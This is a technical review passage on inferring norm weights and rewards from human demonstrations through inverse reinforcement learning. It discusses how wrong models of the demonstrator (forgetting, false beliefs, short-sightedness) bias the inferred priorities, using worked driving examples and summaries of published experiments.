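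The same can happen with norm weights. Suppose the major rule at the sign weighs 2, 5, 20 or 50, and drivers make no random mistakes. A driver with a discount factor of 0.99 brakes in all four cases. A driver with a discount factor of 0.6 counts the violation at about 8% of its full size, so they carry on if the weight is 2 or 5 and brake if it is 20 or 50. A learner that knows the discount factor can therefore infer more about the weight from the short-sighted driver. If the learner assumes 0.99 and sees that driver carry on, none of the four weights fits the behavior.

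Chan and colleagues gave their learner the driver's exact planning horizon, and their second method started its search from the true weights. Each simulation step was a tenth of a second, so a horizon of seven steps probably covered less than a second.

### Errors that shrink as the model improves

Hong and colleagues tested their theorem's prediction of how error in the demonstrator model relates to error in the inferred reward. They started with three gridworlds of 8 by 4 cells. Reaching the goal was worth 3, but the learner knew only that it was worth between 1 and 4. A nearer waypoint was worth 1. Moves went in the wrong direction 30% of the time, sometimes into lava.

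The simulated demonstrators either underestimated how often moves went wrong or had too low a discount factor. The overconfident ones set out for the distant goal too often, and the short-sighted ones settled for the waypoint too often. In both cases, a learner that assumed the demonstrator had correct beliefs and a normal discount factor misjudged the value of the goal. Its error was small when the divergence D between the demonstrator's behavior and the learner's model was small, and grew as D increased.

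The size of the bias was a less reliable guide. The same false belief about stray moves caused a larger error in one gridworld than in the other two, because it changed the demonstrator's behavior more there. A learner's designers would therefore need to know both how strong a bias is and how much it affects choices in the conflicts they observe.

The second set of experiments used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer where the pad was. Some simulated players misjudged the effect of their engines, and others hadn't finished learning the game. The error again fell as the players came closer to the learner's model.

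Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing the game. Many crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, apparently because they didn't allow for gravity. The researchers trained a program to imitate the pooled recordings and used it as the demonstrator. They gave the learner models of the demonstrator that blended near-optimal play with the imitation program in different proportions. The more the model resembled the imitation program, the more accurately the learner located the pad.

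The true answer in this test is known, since everyone was trying to land on the pad. But the researchers also already had the correct model, and each model in the series moved straight toward it. Someone improving a model of real drivers doesn't know which direction is correct, and fixing one bias while missing another could move the model further from the correct one. The learner also inferred only one number in each experiment, so it couldn't confuse one weight with another.

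### How both results can hold

Chan and colleagues found that learning with a wrong model can be worse than not learning at all, and Hong and colleagues found that the error shrinks as the model improves. The example of the driver beside the truck, where the driver's discount factor is 0.6 and the major rule weighs 10, is consistent with both findings. The table shows what a learner infers from how often this driver carries on, for different assumed discount factors.

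| Assumed discount factor | Inferred weight | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.8 | 9.2 |
| 0.9 | 1.3 | 8.7 |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 7.6 |
| 0.7 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| 0.65 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 0 |

Each improvement in the model reduces the error. But a learner that started with a guess of 5 and ignored the driver would have an error of 5, so watching the driver helps that learner only if it assumes a discount factor below about 0.69. Chan and colleagues' noisy model is similar to the top row, and Hong and colleagues measured how the error changes as the model improves.

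Ranking the rules correctly takes less accuracy than estimating the weight. The minor rule has a weight of 1, so a learner that assumes 0.9 already ranks the two rules correctly, though it gives them almost equal weight. This learner would still misjudge a conflict between the major rule and a third rule with a weight of 4.

### Newer experiments

*Supervised Reward Inference* describes a method that learns to predict rewards directly from behavior, without a model of the demonstrator. In a gridworld, a learner trained on 5,000 examples of behavior paired with the rewards behind it recovered nearly all of the achievable return from six types of biased demonstrator. It did at least as well as an older method that first used such examples to learn a model of the demonstrator. Both methods need examples whose rewards are already known.

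Other studies test learners that lack that knowledge. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, simulated drivers who tend to overlook ice on the road. The researchers gave the learner the true reward for reaching the goal and the true penalties for hitting cones and parked cars. To explain why the drivers crossed the ice, the learner could adjust the discount factor, two kinds of randomness and a bonus for driving on ice.

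Even the best fit was poor. The original simulated drivers crossed two ice patches about equally often, but the fitted driver mostly crossed the first one, behaved more erratically and sometimes missed the goal. No bonus for driving on ice can make a driver who knows it is slippery behave like one who overlooks it and plans as if the road were dry. Banerjee and colleagues picked this road layout to show that the failure can occur, so we can't infer from this result how common it is.

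For ignored rules, the closest experiment with real people is in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026). Twelve participants taught a robot arm to carry a mug while keeping it upright, near the table, and away from a laptop and from people. The robot had already learned from demonstrations that neglected one of these goals. The researchers reminded participants of all four goals and asked for three more demonstrations. They then scored the robot's chosen paths against the true goals, from 0 to 1.

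When participants received only a reminder of every goal, their new demonstrations made the robot slightly worse, by 0.018. When the robot named the goal it was unsure about, the new demonstrations improved it by 0.021. Both effects are small, and the explanation wasn't the only cause of the improvement, because the learner also assumed that participants had concentrated on the named goal.

In simulations, Merker and colleagues found that a demonstrator who ignored one goal, height above the table, still produced good paths, because paths that served the other three goals tended to stay low anyway. A learner could misjudge the weight of that goal and still perform well.

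Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, tested limited foresight using data from 52 people crossing simulated roads on foot and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. The standard method assumes that people consider the whole future, while theirs lets the planning horizon change from moment to moment. On roads and traffic not used to fit either method, theirs correctly predicted 65% of pedestrians' actions, compared with 55% for the standard method, and 72% of drivers' actions, compared with 63%.

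The inferred rewards changed much less than the predictions. The rewards from the two methods had a correlation of 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers. Training the new method twice on the same data gave correlations of about 0.80 and 0.87, so changing the assumption about foresight affected the rewards only slightly more than chance variation in training did.

This could mean that the standard method's rewards were nearly right, or that both methods share some other mistake. We can't tell which, because nobody knows the participants' true rewards. The correlation across all situations could also be high despite a reversal in the few where two goals conflict. A program that copied people's choices without inferring any reward was the best predictor for pedestrians, with 69% of actions correct, and tied for first on the highway, with 79%.

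### Norms inferred from someone who has none

An older experiment separates predicting behavior from explaining it even more sharply. Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, inferred norms from demonstrators that had none. In each of 50 trials, they gave every cell of a 4-by-4 grid a random reward and had a simulated agent plan perfectly for those rewards. The agent moved in the intended direction 80% of the time and gave 30 demonstrations of 30 steps each.

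The learner used Kasenberg and Scheutz's 2017 method to find simple temporal logic formulas about which cells the agent was in. A second agent then planned to obey the inferred norm, and Kasenberg and colleagues measured how much of the original reward it collected. In many trials, it earned nearly as much as the demonstrator. The researchers plot the individual results but give no average.

None of these norms correctly explained the behavior, since the demonstrator was only collecting rewards. Kasenberg and colleagues defend the method by appealing to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the strategy of predicting something by treating it as an agent with beliefs and desires, whether or not it has any. Their results support using norm inference in this way, but the researchers don't claim that it identified the demonstrator's motives.

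A likely reason for the good results is that the best plan in such a grid is often to go to a rewarding spot and stay near it. A short formula about being at that spot prescribes almost the same behavior, even though it doesn't capture how the other cells compare.

That comparison matters as soon as the situation changes. Suppose cell A is worth 2, B is worth 1.5 and C is worth −1, and the demonstrator stays at A. The norm "always be at A" reproduces this behavior perfectly. If something blocks the way to A, the demonstrator goes to B. But wherever an agent following the inferred norm goes, it now breaks the norm at every step, so it has no reason to prefer B to C.

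Priorities concern cases where a person can't have what they would most like and has to give something up. Matching someone's behavior in observed situations doesn't establish their priorities, because many sets of weights produce the same behavior there and lead to different behavior only when the available trade-offs change. In Chan and colleagues' merging task, acting on weights with a similarity of only 0.350 to the true ones achieved 86% of the best possible return. That may be good enough for a car that will only ever make that merge. A better test of inferred priorities is whether they predict choices in conflicts that weren't used to infer them.

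### Rewards inferred from someone who follows a norm

Kasenberg and colleagues also tested the reverse case, using a standard reward-learning algorithm on a demonstrator that followed a norm. A caregiving robot had to provide care if the patient's most recent signal gave consent, and stop if that signal withdrew it. At each step, the patient gave consent with probability 0.1 and withdrew it with probability 0.1. The algorithm inferred a reward from 30 demonstrations of 30 steps each, then acted on that reward. In 500 trials, it chose the wrong action in 30–70% of steps, about as often as a coin flip would.

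Kasenberg and colleagues attribute this to memory. The right action depends on the last signal, which the current state includes only if the signal has just come. But the state also includes whether the robot gave care at the previous step, so after the patient's first signal, the robot can obey the norm perfectly by repeating its last action until a new signal comes.

The learner couldn't arrive at this rule because its reward depended only on the state. The probabilities of the next states depend on whether the robot gives care, not on its current state, so the same action is best in every state. The learner can therefore only recommend always giving care, never giving it, or treating the two as equally good. A reward that also depended on the action could favor repeating the last one, so the experiment shows the limits of state-only rewards, not of reward inference in general.

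An advocate of reward inference could also add the patient's current wishes to the state. Kasenberg and colleagues reply that designers can't know in advance which parts of the past a norm will depend on, whereas norm inference builds the memory that each candidate formula needs. This is a good reply, but they didn't run norm inference on this task. They expected that it could find the consent norm in principle but would take a long time.

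### What nobody has measured

Neither of these tests involved a conflict between norms, and Kasenberg and colleagues left for future work the question of which norms matter most. As of late 2026, no published experiment appears to have given demonstrators known norm weights, introduced the four mismatches and measured the error in the inferred weights.

| Mismatch | Closest experiments | What they measured |
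|---|---|---|
| Ignored rules | Merker and colleagues | How good the robot's paths were by the true goals |
| Missing or misworded rules | The coffee-carrying robot with an unlisted goal | The robot's confidence in the goals on its list |
| Different beliefs | Chan and colleagues, Hong and colleagues, Banerjee and colleagues | Probability of the true reward, error in a single number, fit to behavior |
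| Short-sightedness | Chan and colleagues, Hong and colleagues, Kim and colleagues | Probability of the true reward, error in a single number, accuracy of predictions |

The weight of 1.7 inferred for the forgetful driver is therefore a calculation that has not been checked against measurements of real drivers. Comparisons with human judgments, such as the one by Chang and colleagues, don't measure the error in inferred weights either, because nobody knows the annotators' true weights.

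The experiments also do not show what happens when mismatches occur together. Chan and colleagues gave each demonstrator a single bias, but a real driver may forget a rule, misjudge a risk and fail to look ahead on the same stretch of road. The resulting errors could add up or partly cancel.

A simulation could supply much of the missing evidence, since the experimenter would set the weights and the mismatches. Testing people is harder, but an experimenter could deduct a known amount from their pay for each rule they break. The deductions would serve as the true weights if participants cared about little else in the task.

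## Detecting a wrong demonstrator model and correcting for it

An experimenter who sets the weights can see when a learner gets them wrong. In ordinary use nobody knows the true weights, so a learner has to find signs of a wrong demonstrator model in the behavior itself.

### Warning signs

One sign of a wrong demonstrator model is a low fitted choice precision, β. When no set of weights explains the choices well, the choices look partly random and the fitted β falls. Since β and the weights only appear multiplied together, the learner has to fix the size of the weights before estimating β, for instance by requiring their squares to add up to 1. On that scale, the attentive driver with weights of 4 and 2 has a β of √(4² + 2²) ≈ 4.5. The driver who forgets the clearance rule in 60% of encounters crosses the line 42% of the time on the narrow road and 47% of the time where a close pass takes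 two steps. Weights of 0.19 and 0.50 fit both rates and give a β of 0.53.

A β that low doesn't identify the cause, because a driver who cares little about either rule would produce it too.

Errors may also cluster by context. Suppose a learner pools empty and busy roads and fits a crossing rate of 57% to the driver with the hidden rule against making others brake. The total number of crossings matches the prediction, but the driver crosses 88% of the time on empty roads and 27% on busy ones. With ten encounters on each kind of road, the expected gap is nearly three standard errors. The learner can find this pattern only if it recorded the traffic. If the relevant context is a honk and the recording has no sound, the errors look random.

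A learner can also fit each kind of situation separately and check whether the weights agree. If it knows that the line weight is 2, it infers a clearance weight of 1.7 from the forgetful driver on the narrow road, 0.9 where a close pass takes two steps, and 0.8 on the wide road. The driver beside the truck has a discount factor of 0.6. A learner that assumes 0.99 infers a weight of 10 from this driver when the sign is immediately ahead, 2.2 when it is three steps away, and 0.8 when it is five steps away. The weights would also change if the driver's priorities depended on context, but it would be odd for a priority to decline steadily with distance from the sign.

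### Errors that leave no trace

These signs appear only if the mismatch affects some of the data differently from the rest. If all the data come from busy roads, the weights of 4 and 5 inferred from the driver with the hidden rule fit every choice, so the errors don't cluster and every subset gives the same weights. The fitted β is √(4² + 5²) = 6.4, so the learner is more confident than it would be with a driver who had no hidden rule.

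A constant false belief is just as hard to detect. A false belief and a low weight can both explain why the demonstrator leaves the broken glass. Every possible record of these choices has the same probability under either explanation, so no statistical test can tell the two apart.

Choosing what to observe doesn't necessarily help a learner detect that its model of the demonstrator is wrong. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* considers demonstrators whose behavior always fits some reward close to the true one. In this case, the learned reward transfers to new environments about as well as the demonstrator's own behavior does, but some bias remains however many demonstrations the learner sees. To detect the error, the learner needs a situation where the mismatch between the demonstrator and the model has a different effect.

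### Observations that separate a mismatch from a priority

The table lists one such situation for each running example. The third column applies if the inferred weight is the demonstrator's real priority, and the fourth applies if the mismatch produced it.

| Suspected mismatch | New observation | If the priority is real | If the mismatch is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored rule | Passes without a conflict, on the wide road | Passes too close 16% of the time | Passes too close 31% of the time |
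| Hidden rule about braking | Cyclists on an empty road | Crosses the line 27% of the time | Crosses the line 88% of the time |
| False belief about the glass | The human is visibly stepping into the room, and clearing the glass takes ten steps of damage | Leaves the glass | Clears the glass |
| Short-sightedness | The same sign at different distances | Brakes 44% of the time five steps away and 45% immediately ahead | Brakes 44% of the time five steps away and 99.99% immediately ahead |

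A new situation can differ from the original in more ways than the one being tested. For example, drivers may go faster on empty roads, and a close pass at high speed is worse. The test for short-sightedness also can't rule out that the driver expects the truck to turn off before the sign, which would produce the same pattern. Running the test on a stretch of road with no exits would rule that out.

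### Testing for forgetting

Suppose the learner suspects that its clearance weight of 1.7 comes from forgetting. It watches 100 passes on the wide road, and 31 of them are too close. Before rounding, the forgetful-driver model predicts a violation in 30.72% of passes and the low-weight model in 15.54%. The ratio of the probabilities they give to this record is

(0.3072 / 0.1554)³¹ × (0.6928 / 0.8446)⁶⁹ ≈ 1,700.

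Each close pass is about twice as likely under forgetting, and each compliant pass is about 1.2 times as likely under the low weight. Overall, the record is about 1,700 times as likely under forgetting. A learner that had considered forgetting a tenth as likely as the low weight beforehand would still end up with odds of about 170 to 1 in favor of forgetting.

The ratio assumes the weight is exactly 1.7. If the learner estimated it from only 100 narrow-road encounters with 42 crossings, a lower weight might fit both roads reasonably well. The weight that best fits both is about 1.28, which predicts crossings in 33% of narrow-road encounters and close passes in 22% of wide-road ones. Compared with that weight, the two sets of 100 encounters favor forgetting by only about 60 to 1.

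The calculation also treats the passes as independent. If a driver is distracted for whole trips at a time, 100 passes on ten trips provide much less information than 100 passes on separate trips. The calculation still assumes that a driver who has forgotten the rule passes too close half the time, and the learner should check this assumption before relying on either ratio.

### Adding the bias to the model

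Once a test points to a mismatch, the learner can revise the demonstrator model to account for it. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. Its model describes a person by five unknowns: how much each outcome is worth to them, what they believe, whether they discount and foresee their own changes of mind, how steeply they discount, and how random their choices are. A program simulates how a person with each combination of these would plan, then uses Bayes' rule to infer which combinations best explain the observed actions.

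Simulated people walk through a small town to find a meal. One heads for a vegetarian cafe, passes a donut store on the way and goes in. Under the model, either her choices are very random or she failed to foresee the temptation. In the second case, she values the cafe more than the donuts, but not by enough to resist them.

In another example, someone eats donuts on two occasions and on a third takes a detour to the cafe that avoids every donut store. A model that doesn't allow for inconsistency infers that this person prefers donuts. The model of Evans and colleagues gives a probability of 0.59 that they prefer the cafe, and 54% of 50 human judges also judged that they preferred it.

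A probability of 0.59 is not much better than a coin flip, and it depends on how much randomness the model allows for in advance. The detour also has other possible explanations, such as that the person was walking to a noodle shop without knowing it was closed. Evans and colleagues could compare their model only with other people's guesses, which may share its mistakes.

For norm weights, the learner would infer the discount factor too. Suppose it considers weights of 1 and 10 for the major rule at the sign and discount factors of 0.6 and 0.99, with all four combinations equally likely. It sees the driver carry on when the sign is five steps ahead. The probability of the true weight, 10, falls from 50% to 31%, whereas it fell to 0.04% for the learner that assumed a discount factor of 0.99. If the driver then brakes five times when the sign is immediately ahead, the probability rises to 94%.

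Chan and colleagues found that assuming the right type of bias is often enough, even if the assumed strength is wrong. But someone has to think of that type first. For example, Kim, Jeong and colleagues' 2026 method uses a changing planning horizon, so it can model many degrees of short-sightedness but not a demonstrator who has forgotten a rule.

### Inferring beliefs from tasks with known goals

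Reddy reverses the usual problem by first inferring people's beliefs from their behavior in tasks whose rewards the learner is given. The learner searches for beliefs about the effects of actions that would make this behavior nearly optimal, then keeps those beliefs fixed while it infers the rewards in new tasks.

Many sets of beliefs can fit the same behavior equally well. If someone performs only one task, the learner can explain any behavior by assuming that the person expects every action to lead straight to the target. Reddy uses two remedies. People perform several tasks with different targets, which rules out that explanation, and the learner considers only beliefs in which each action has an effect that some action can actually produce. Both remedies made the inferred beliefs more accurate in simulations. A method that inferred rewards and beliefs at the same time did better than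 chance but much worse than Reddy's.

In the study, 12 participants played Lunar Lander. Their actions made the most sense if they believed the game ran more slowly than it did. A program then replaced each action with one that would have the effect the player seemed to expect, and players landed more often and crashed less. This result supports the inferred beliefs but doesn't confirm them, because a program that steadies the spacecraft might help even if those beliefs were wrong. In continuous tasks like this one, the method described beliefs with at most seven numbers, and a driver's beliefs about traffic may need many more.

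In the glass example, an experimenter could create a task with a known penalty. Suppose the demonstrator loses 5,000 points if the human walks in while a job is unfinished, and would give up at most 20 points to avoid that risk. This implies they believe the human will walk in with probability 20 / 5,000 = 0.004. Next to the broken glass, they would accept a penalty of up to 160 to prevent an injury, so the weight on injury is 160 / 0.004 = 40,000. The correction works only if they have the same belief in both tasks, and broken glass might make them think harder about who is nearby.

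Banerjee and colleagues also started from known rewards in their 2025 work on drivers who overlook ice. Drivers' rewards are rarely known in real traffic, so this kind of calibration needs an experiment.

### Learning the bias from data

Someone who doesn't know which biases to expect could try to learn them. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained a neural network to imitate the demonstrator's planning. The network receives a map and a reward function and predicts what the demonstrator will do. They tested two algorithms:

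1. With known rewards, the network learns from 7,000 tasks whose rewards the learner knows. The learner then freezes the network and adjusts the rewards of 1,000 other tasks until the predictions match the behavior.
2. Without known rewards, the network first learns to imitate a simulated perfect planner. The learner then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the demonstrator.

Both assume that the demonstrator plans in the same way in similar tasks. The second also assumes that they plan fairly well.

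Shah and colleagues tested 12 kinds of simulated demonstrator on 14-by-14 grids, including short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident ones. They measured how much of the best possible reward an agent would collect by acting on the inferred rewards. The algorithm with known rewards reached 89.5% on average, and the one without known rewards reached 86.4%. With the same kind of network, assuming that the demonstrator chose noisily gave 79.7%, and assuming that it planned perfectly gave 67.0%. The algorithm without known rewards reached only 2.6% when it was not first trained on a perfect planner.

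The networks were also poor planners. When the demonstrator planned perfectly, an exact planning program recovered 98.1% of the reward, while the first algorithm recovered 86.9%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighs what a learner gains from flexibility, but their results are more mixed. When the demonstrator planned correctly but made random mistakes, the exact program recovered only 8.7%, while the first algorithm recovered 91.4%.

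*Supervised Reward Inference* predicts rewards directly instead of using the planning network. This also works for behavior that never achieves the goal. In one test, a simulated robot arm reached toward where an object belonged without picking anything up. A policy trained on the inferred reward closed 82% of the distance to the goal, compared with 90% for a policy trained on the true reward.

That test used 1,280 training tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states labeled with their rewards. A version with harder demonstrations made almost no progress with 80 tasks and 100 labels per task. The inferred reward sometimes had false peaks in regions the labels didn't cover, which a policy could exploit.

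Inferring norm weights this way would require training a network on drivers whose weights are known. A simulator could generate these drivers by drawing their weights, lapses, beliefs and discount factors at random, and the network could learn to recover the weights. But the method depends on real demonstrators resembling the simulated ones. If no simulated driver forgot a rule in more than 30% of encounters, the network would probably misestimate the weights of a driver who forgets it in 60%. The method still makes assumptions about demonstrators, but in the simulator instead of the choice formula.

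### Lowering confidence when nothing fits

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification*, a robot carrying coffee inferred β separately for each candidate set of weights. If β is low for all of them, the robot can stop and ask, discard the input, or plan with what it believed before. Discarding the input needs no special rule, because at β = 0 every set of weights predicts the same random behavior, so the observation leaves their probabilities unchanged.

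When a person pushes the robot's arm to correct it, the robot compares the push with the smallest push that would have changed the listed features by the same amount. Someone who wants the cup closer to the table pushes straight down, which is efficient. Pushing to keep the cup upright is an inefficient way to change its height, so the robot infers that the reason for the push may not be among its listed features and barely changes its weights. With a fixed β, the same corrections made the arm swing up and down.

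This protects the robot from learning something false, but it doesn't teach it what the person wanted. A learner of norm weights could use the same method to ignore the forgetful driver, whose β is 0.53, but it would still accept the driver with the hidden rule, whose β is 6.4.

Merker and colleagues give each feature its own β and try to identify which features the demonstrator neglected. Their robot measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations. If someone keeps the cup level every time but passes the laptop at very different distances, they probably weren't paying attention to the laptop. The robot compares this variation with that of simulated demonstrators who did or didn't pursue the feature, then requests new demonstrations that take the neglected feature into account. A language model first removes features that are irrelevant to the task, since people vary those too.

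The robot has to ask because the variation alone can't show whether the person forgot the laptop or doesn't care about it. Asking worked less well with people than in simulation. In Merker and colleagues' user study, the new demonstrations made the robot worse by 0.017 unless the learner assumed that participants had concentrated on the named feature. Participants also became less consistent about the other features. A dashboard light for cyclists could similarly make drivers forget the line.

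For norms, the hidden variable would have to change from one encounter to the next, because a driver can remember a rule at one junction and forget it at the next. The probability of a choice is then

P(choice) = Σ over sets of remembered norms a of P(a) × P(choice | only the norms in a count).

With the 19 rules of the ScenicRules benchmark, there are 2¹⁹ = 524,288 sets of rules that a demonstrator might forget. A learner would have to simplify, for instance by assuming that people forget each rule independently. That assumption fails if a phone call makes a driver forget several rules at once.

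### The price of a richer model

A model that allows for forgetting can explain the same behavior in more ways. Every row of the next table uses a line weight of 2 and predicts that the driver crosses in 42% of encounters on the narrow road.

| Clearance weight | Share of encounters in which the driver forgets it | Crosses on the narrow road | Passes too close on the wide road |
|---|---|---|---|
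| 1.7 | 0 | 42% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.20 | 42% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 42% | 27% |
| 4 | 0.60 | 42% | 31% |
| 6 | 0.65 | 42% | 32% |
| Unlimited | 0.65 | 42% | 33% |

Observing the wide road helps answer some questions more than others. If 31 of 100 passes there are too close, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 40%. That excludes the rows with weights of 1.7 and 2, so the learner can conclude that clearance ranks above the line, provided it knows the narrow-road rate well. Distinguishing a weight of 4 from one of 400 would take more than 2,000 passes, because their predictions differ by only two percentage points.

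The richer model gives the right ranking but a very imprecise weight, whereas the simpler model gives a precise weight of 1.7 and the wrong ranking. The richer model's result is enough if the norms are strictly ranked, but a planner that has to trade three steps across the line against one close pass needs a more precise weight.

If the demonstrator model can be anything, the learner can't infer even the ranking. Shah and colleagues recount a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that for any reward function, some way of planning produces the observed behavior. The simplest example is a planner that ignores the reward and always does what the demonstrator did. Another example is a planner that seeks the worst option. On the narrow road, suppose a driver has weights of 2 for clearance and 4 for the line, but tries to do as much wrong as possible. This driver crosses 88% of the time, the same as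 the attentive driver who ranks the rules the other way around.

With norms, that second explanation is easy to reject, because such a driver would also pass too close 88% of the time on the wide road, where the attentive driver does so 2% of the time. Behavior in situations where norms don't conflict is weak evidence about their priorities but strong evidence about whether someone is trying to follow them. Other combinations of weights and biases are much harder to rule out. A learner can compare them by how well they predict behavior in situations it didn't use for fitting. If they predict equally well, it has to decide what to do without knowing which is right.

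### When several rankings still fit

A cautious learner can keep every explanation that the data allow. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) describe such a learner in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. It doesn't need a formula for how people make mistakes. For each demonstrator, someone sets a limit on how far their behavior could be from optimal, and the learner keeps every reward function under which all the demonstrators are within their limits.

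Scaled to add up to 1, the true norm weights of 4 and 2 become 0.67 and 0.33. The forgetful driver squeezes past in 58% of narrow-road encounters, for an average extra penalty of 0.58 × (0.67 − 0.33), or about 0.19. With a stated limit of 0.2 on this penalty, the learner keeps every clearance weight from 0.26 to 0.67, a range that includes both rankings of the norms. An attentive driver with the same weights and a limit of 0.04 narrows the range to 0.48–0.67, nearly all of it above 0.5, where the ranking is correct.

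The guarantee depends on no limit being too strict, which Kim and colleagues assume. With a limit of 0.1 for the forgetful driver, for example, the learner would keep only weights from 0.38 to 0.59 and exclude the true one. Looser limits are less likely to exclude the true weight, but they also exclude fewer wrong ones, and no limit excludes a reward that treats everything as equally good.

A learner can act without knowing which candidate weight is right if all of them lead to the same action. On the narrow road, for example, clearance weights of 3, 4 and 400 all lead to crossing. When the candidates lead to different actions, the learner can look for one that does tolerably well under all of them. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) takes this approach, seeking a policy that performs well under any reward in a class assumed to contain the true one.

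Suppose the weight of protecting humans could be 1,280 or 40,000, the human is stepping toward the glass, and clearing it carries a penalty of 2,000. If the robot clears the glass and the weight is 1,280, it incurs a penalty 720 higher than necessary. If it leaves the glass and the weight is 40,000, the excess is 38,000, so clearing the glass limits the worst mistake. But a robot that always limits the worst mistake can be swayed by the most extreme weight it considers, and one absurdly high candidate could make it damage itself over a negligible risk.

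Asking demonstrators questions can resolve uncertainty that remains after watching them, although their answers may make their driving sound better than it is. How the robot asks also matters. Participants often misjudged which feature was the problem when Merker and colleagues' robot showed them what it had learned instead of naming the neglected feature. Still, five of the 12 participants preferred the version with the robot's movement, and five preferred the explanation. Merker and colleagues suggest asking whether a feature matters before asking for more demonstrations. A robot can't name a rule that is missing from its list, so to find hidden rules it would need to ask an open question, such as why the driver stayed in lane.

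We can use the remaining candidates to choose a question for the driver, such as whether they would cross the line for three steps to avoid one close pass of the cyclist. With a line weight of 2, crossing for three steps has a penalty of 6, so a driver with a clearance weight of 3 or 4 should say no and one with a weight of 400 should say yes. The question also mentions the cyclist, so the driver can't forget the clearance rule while answering.
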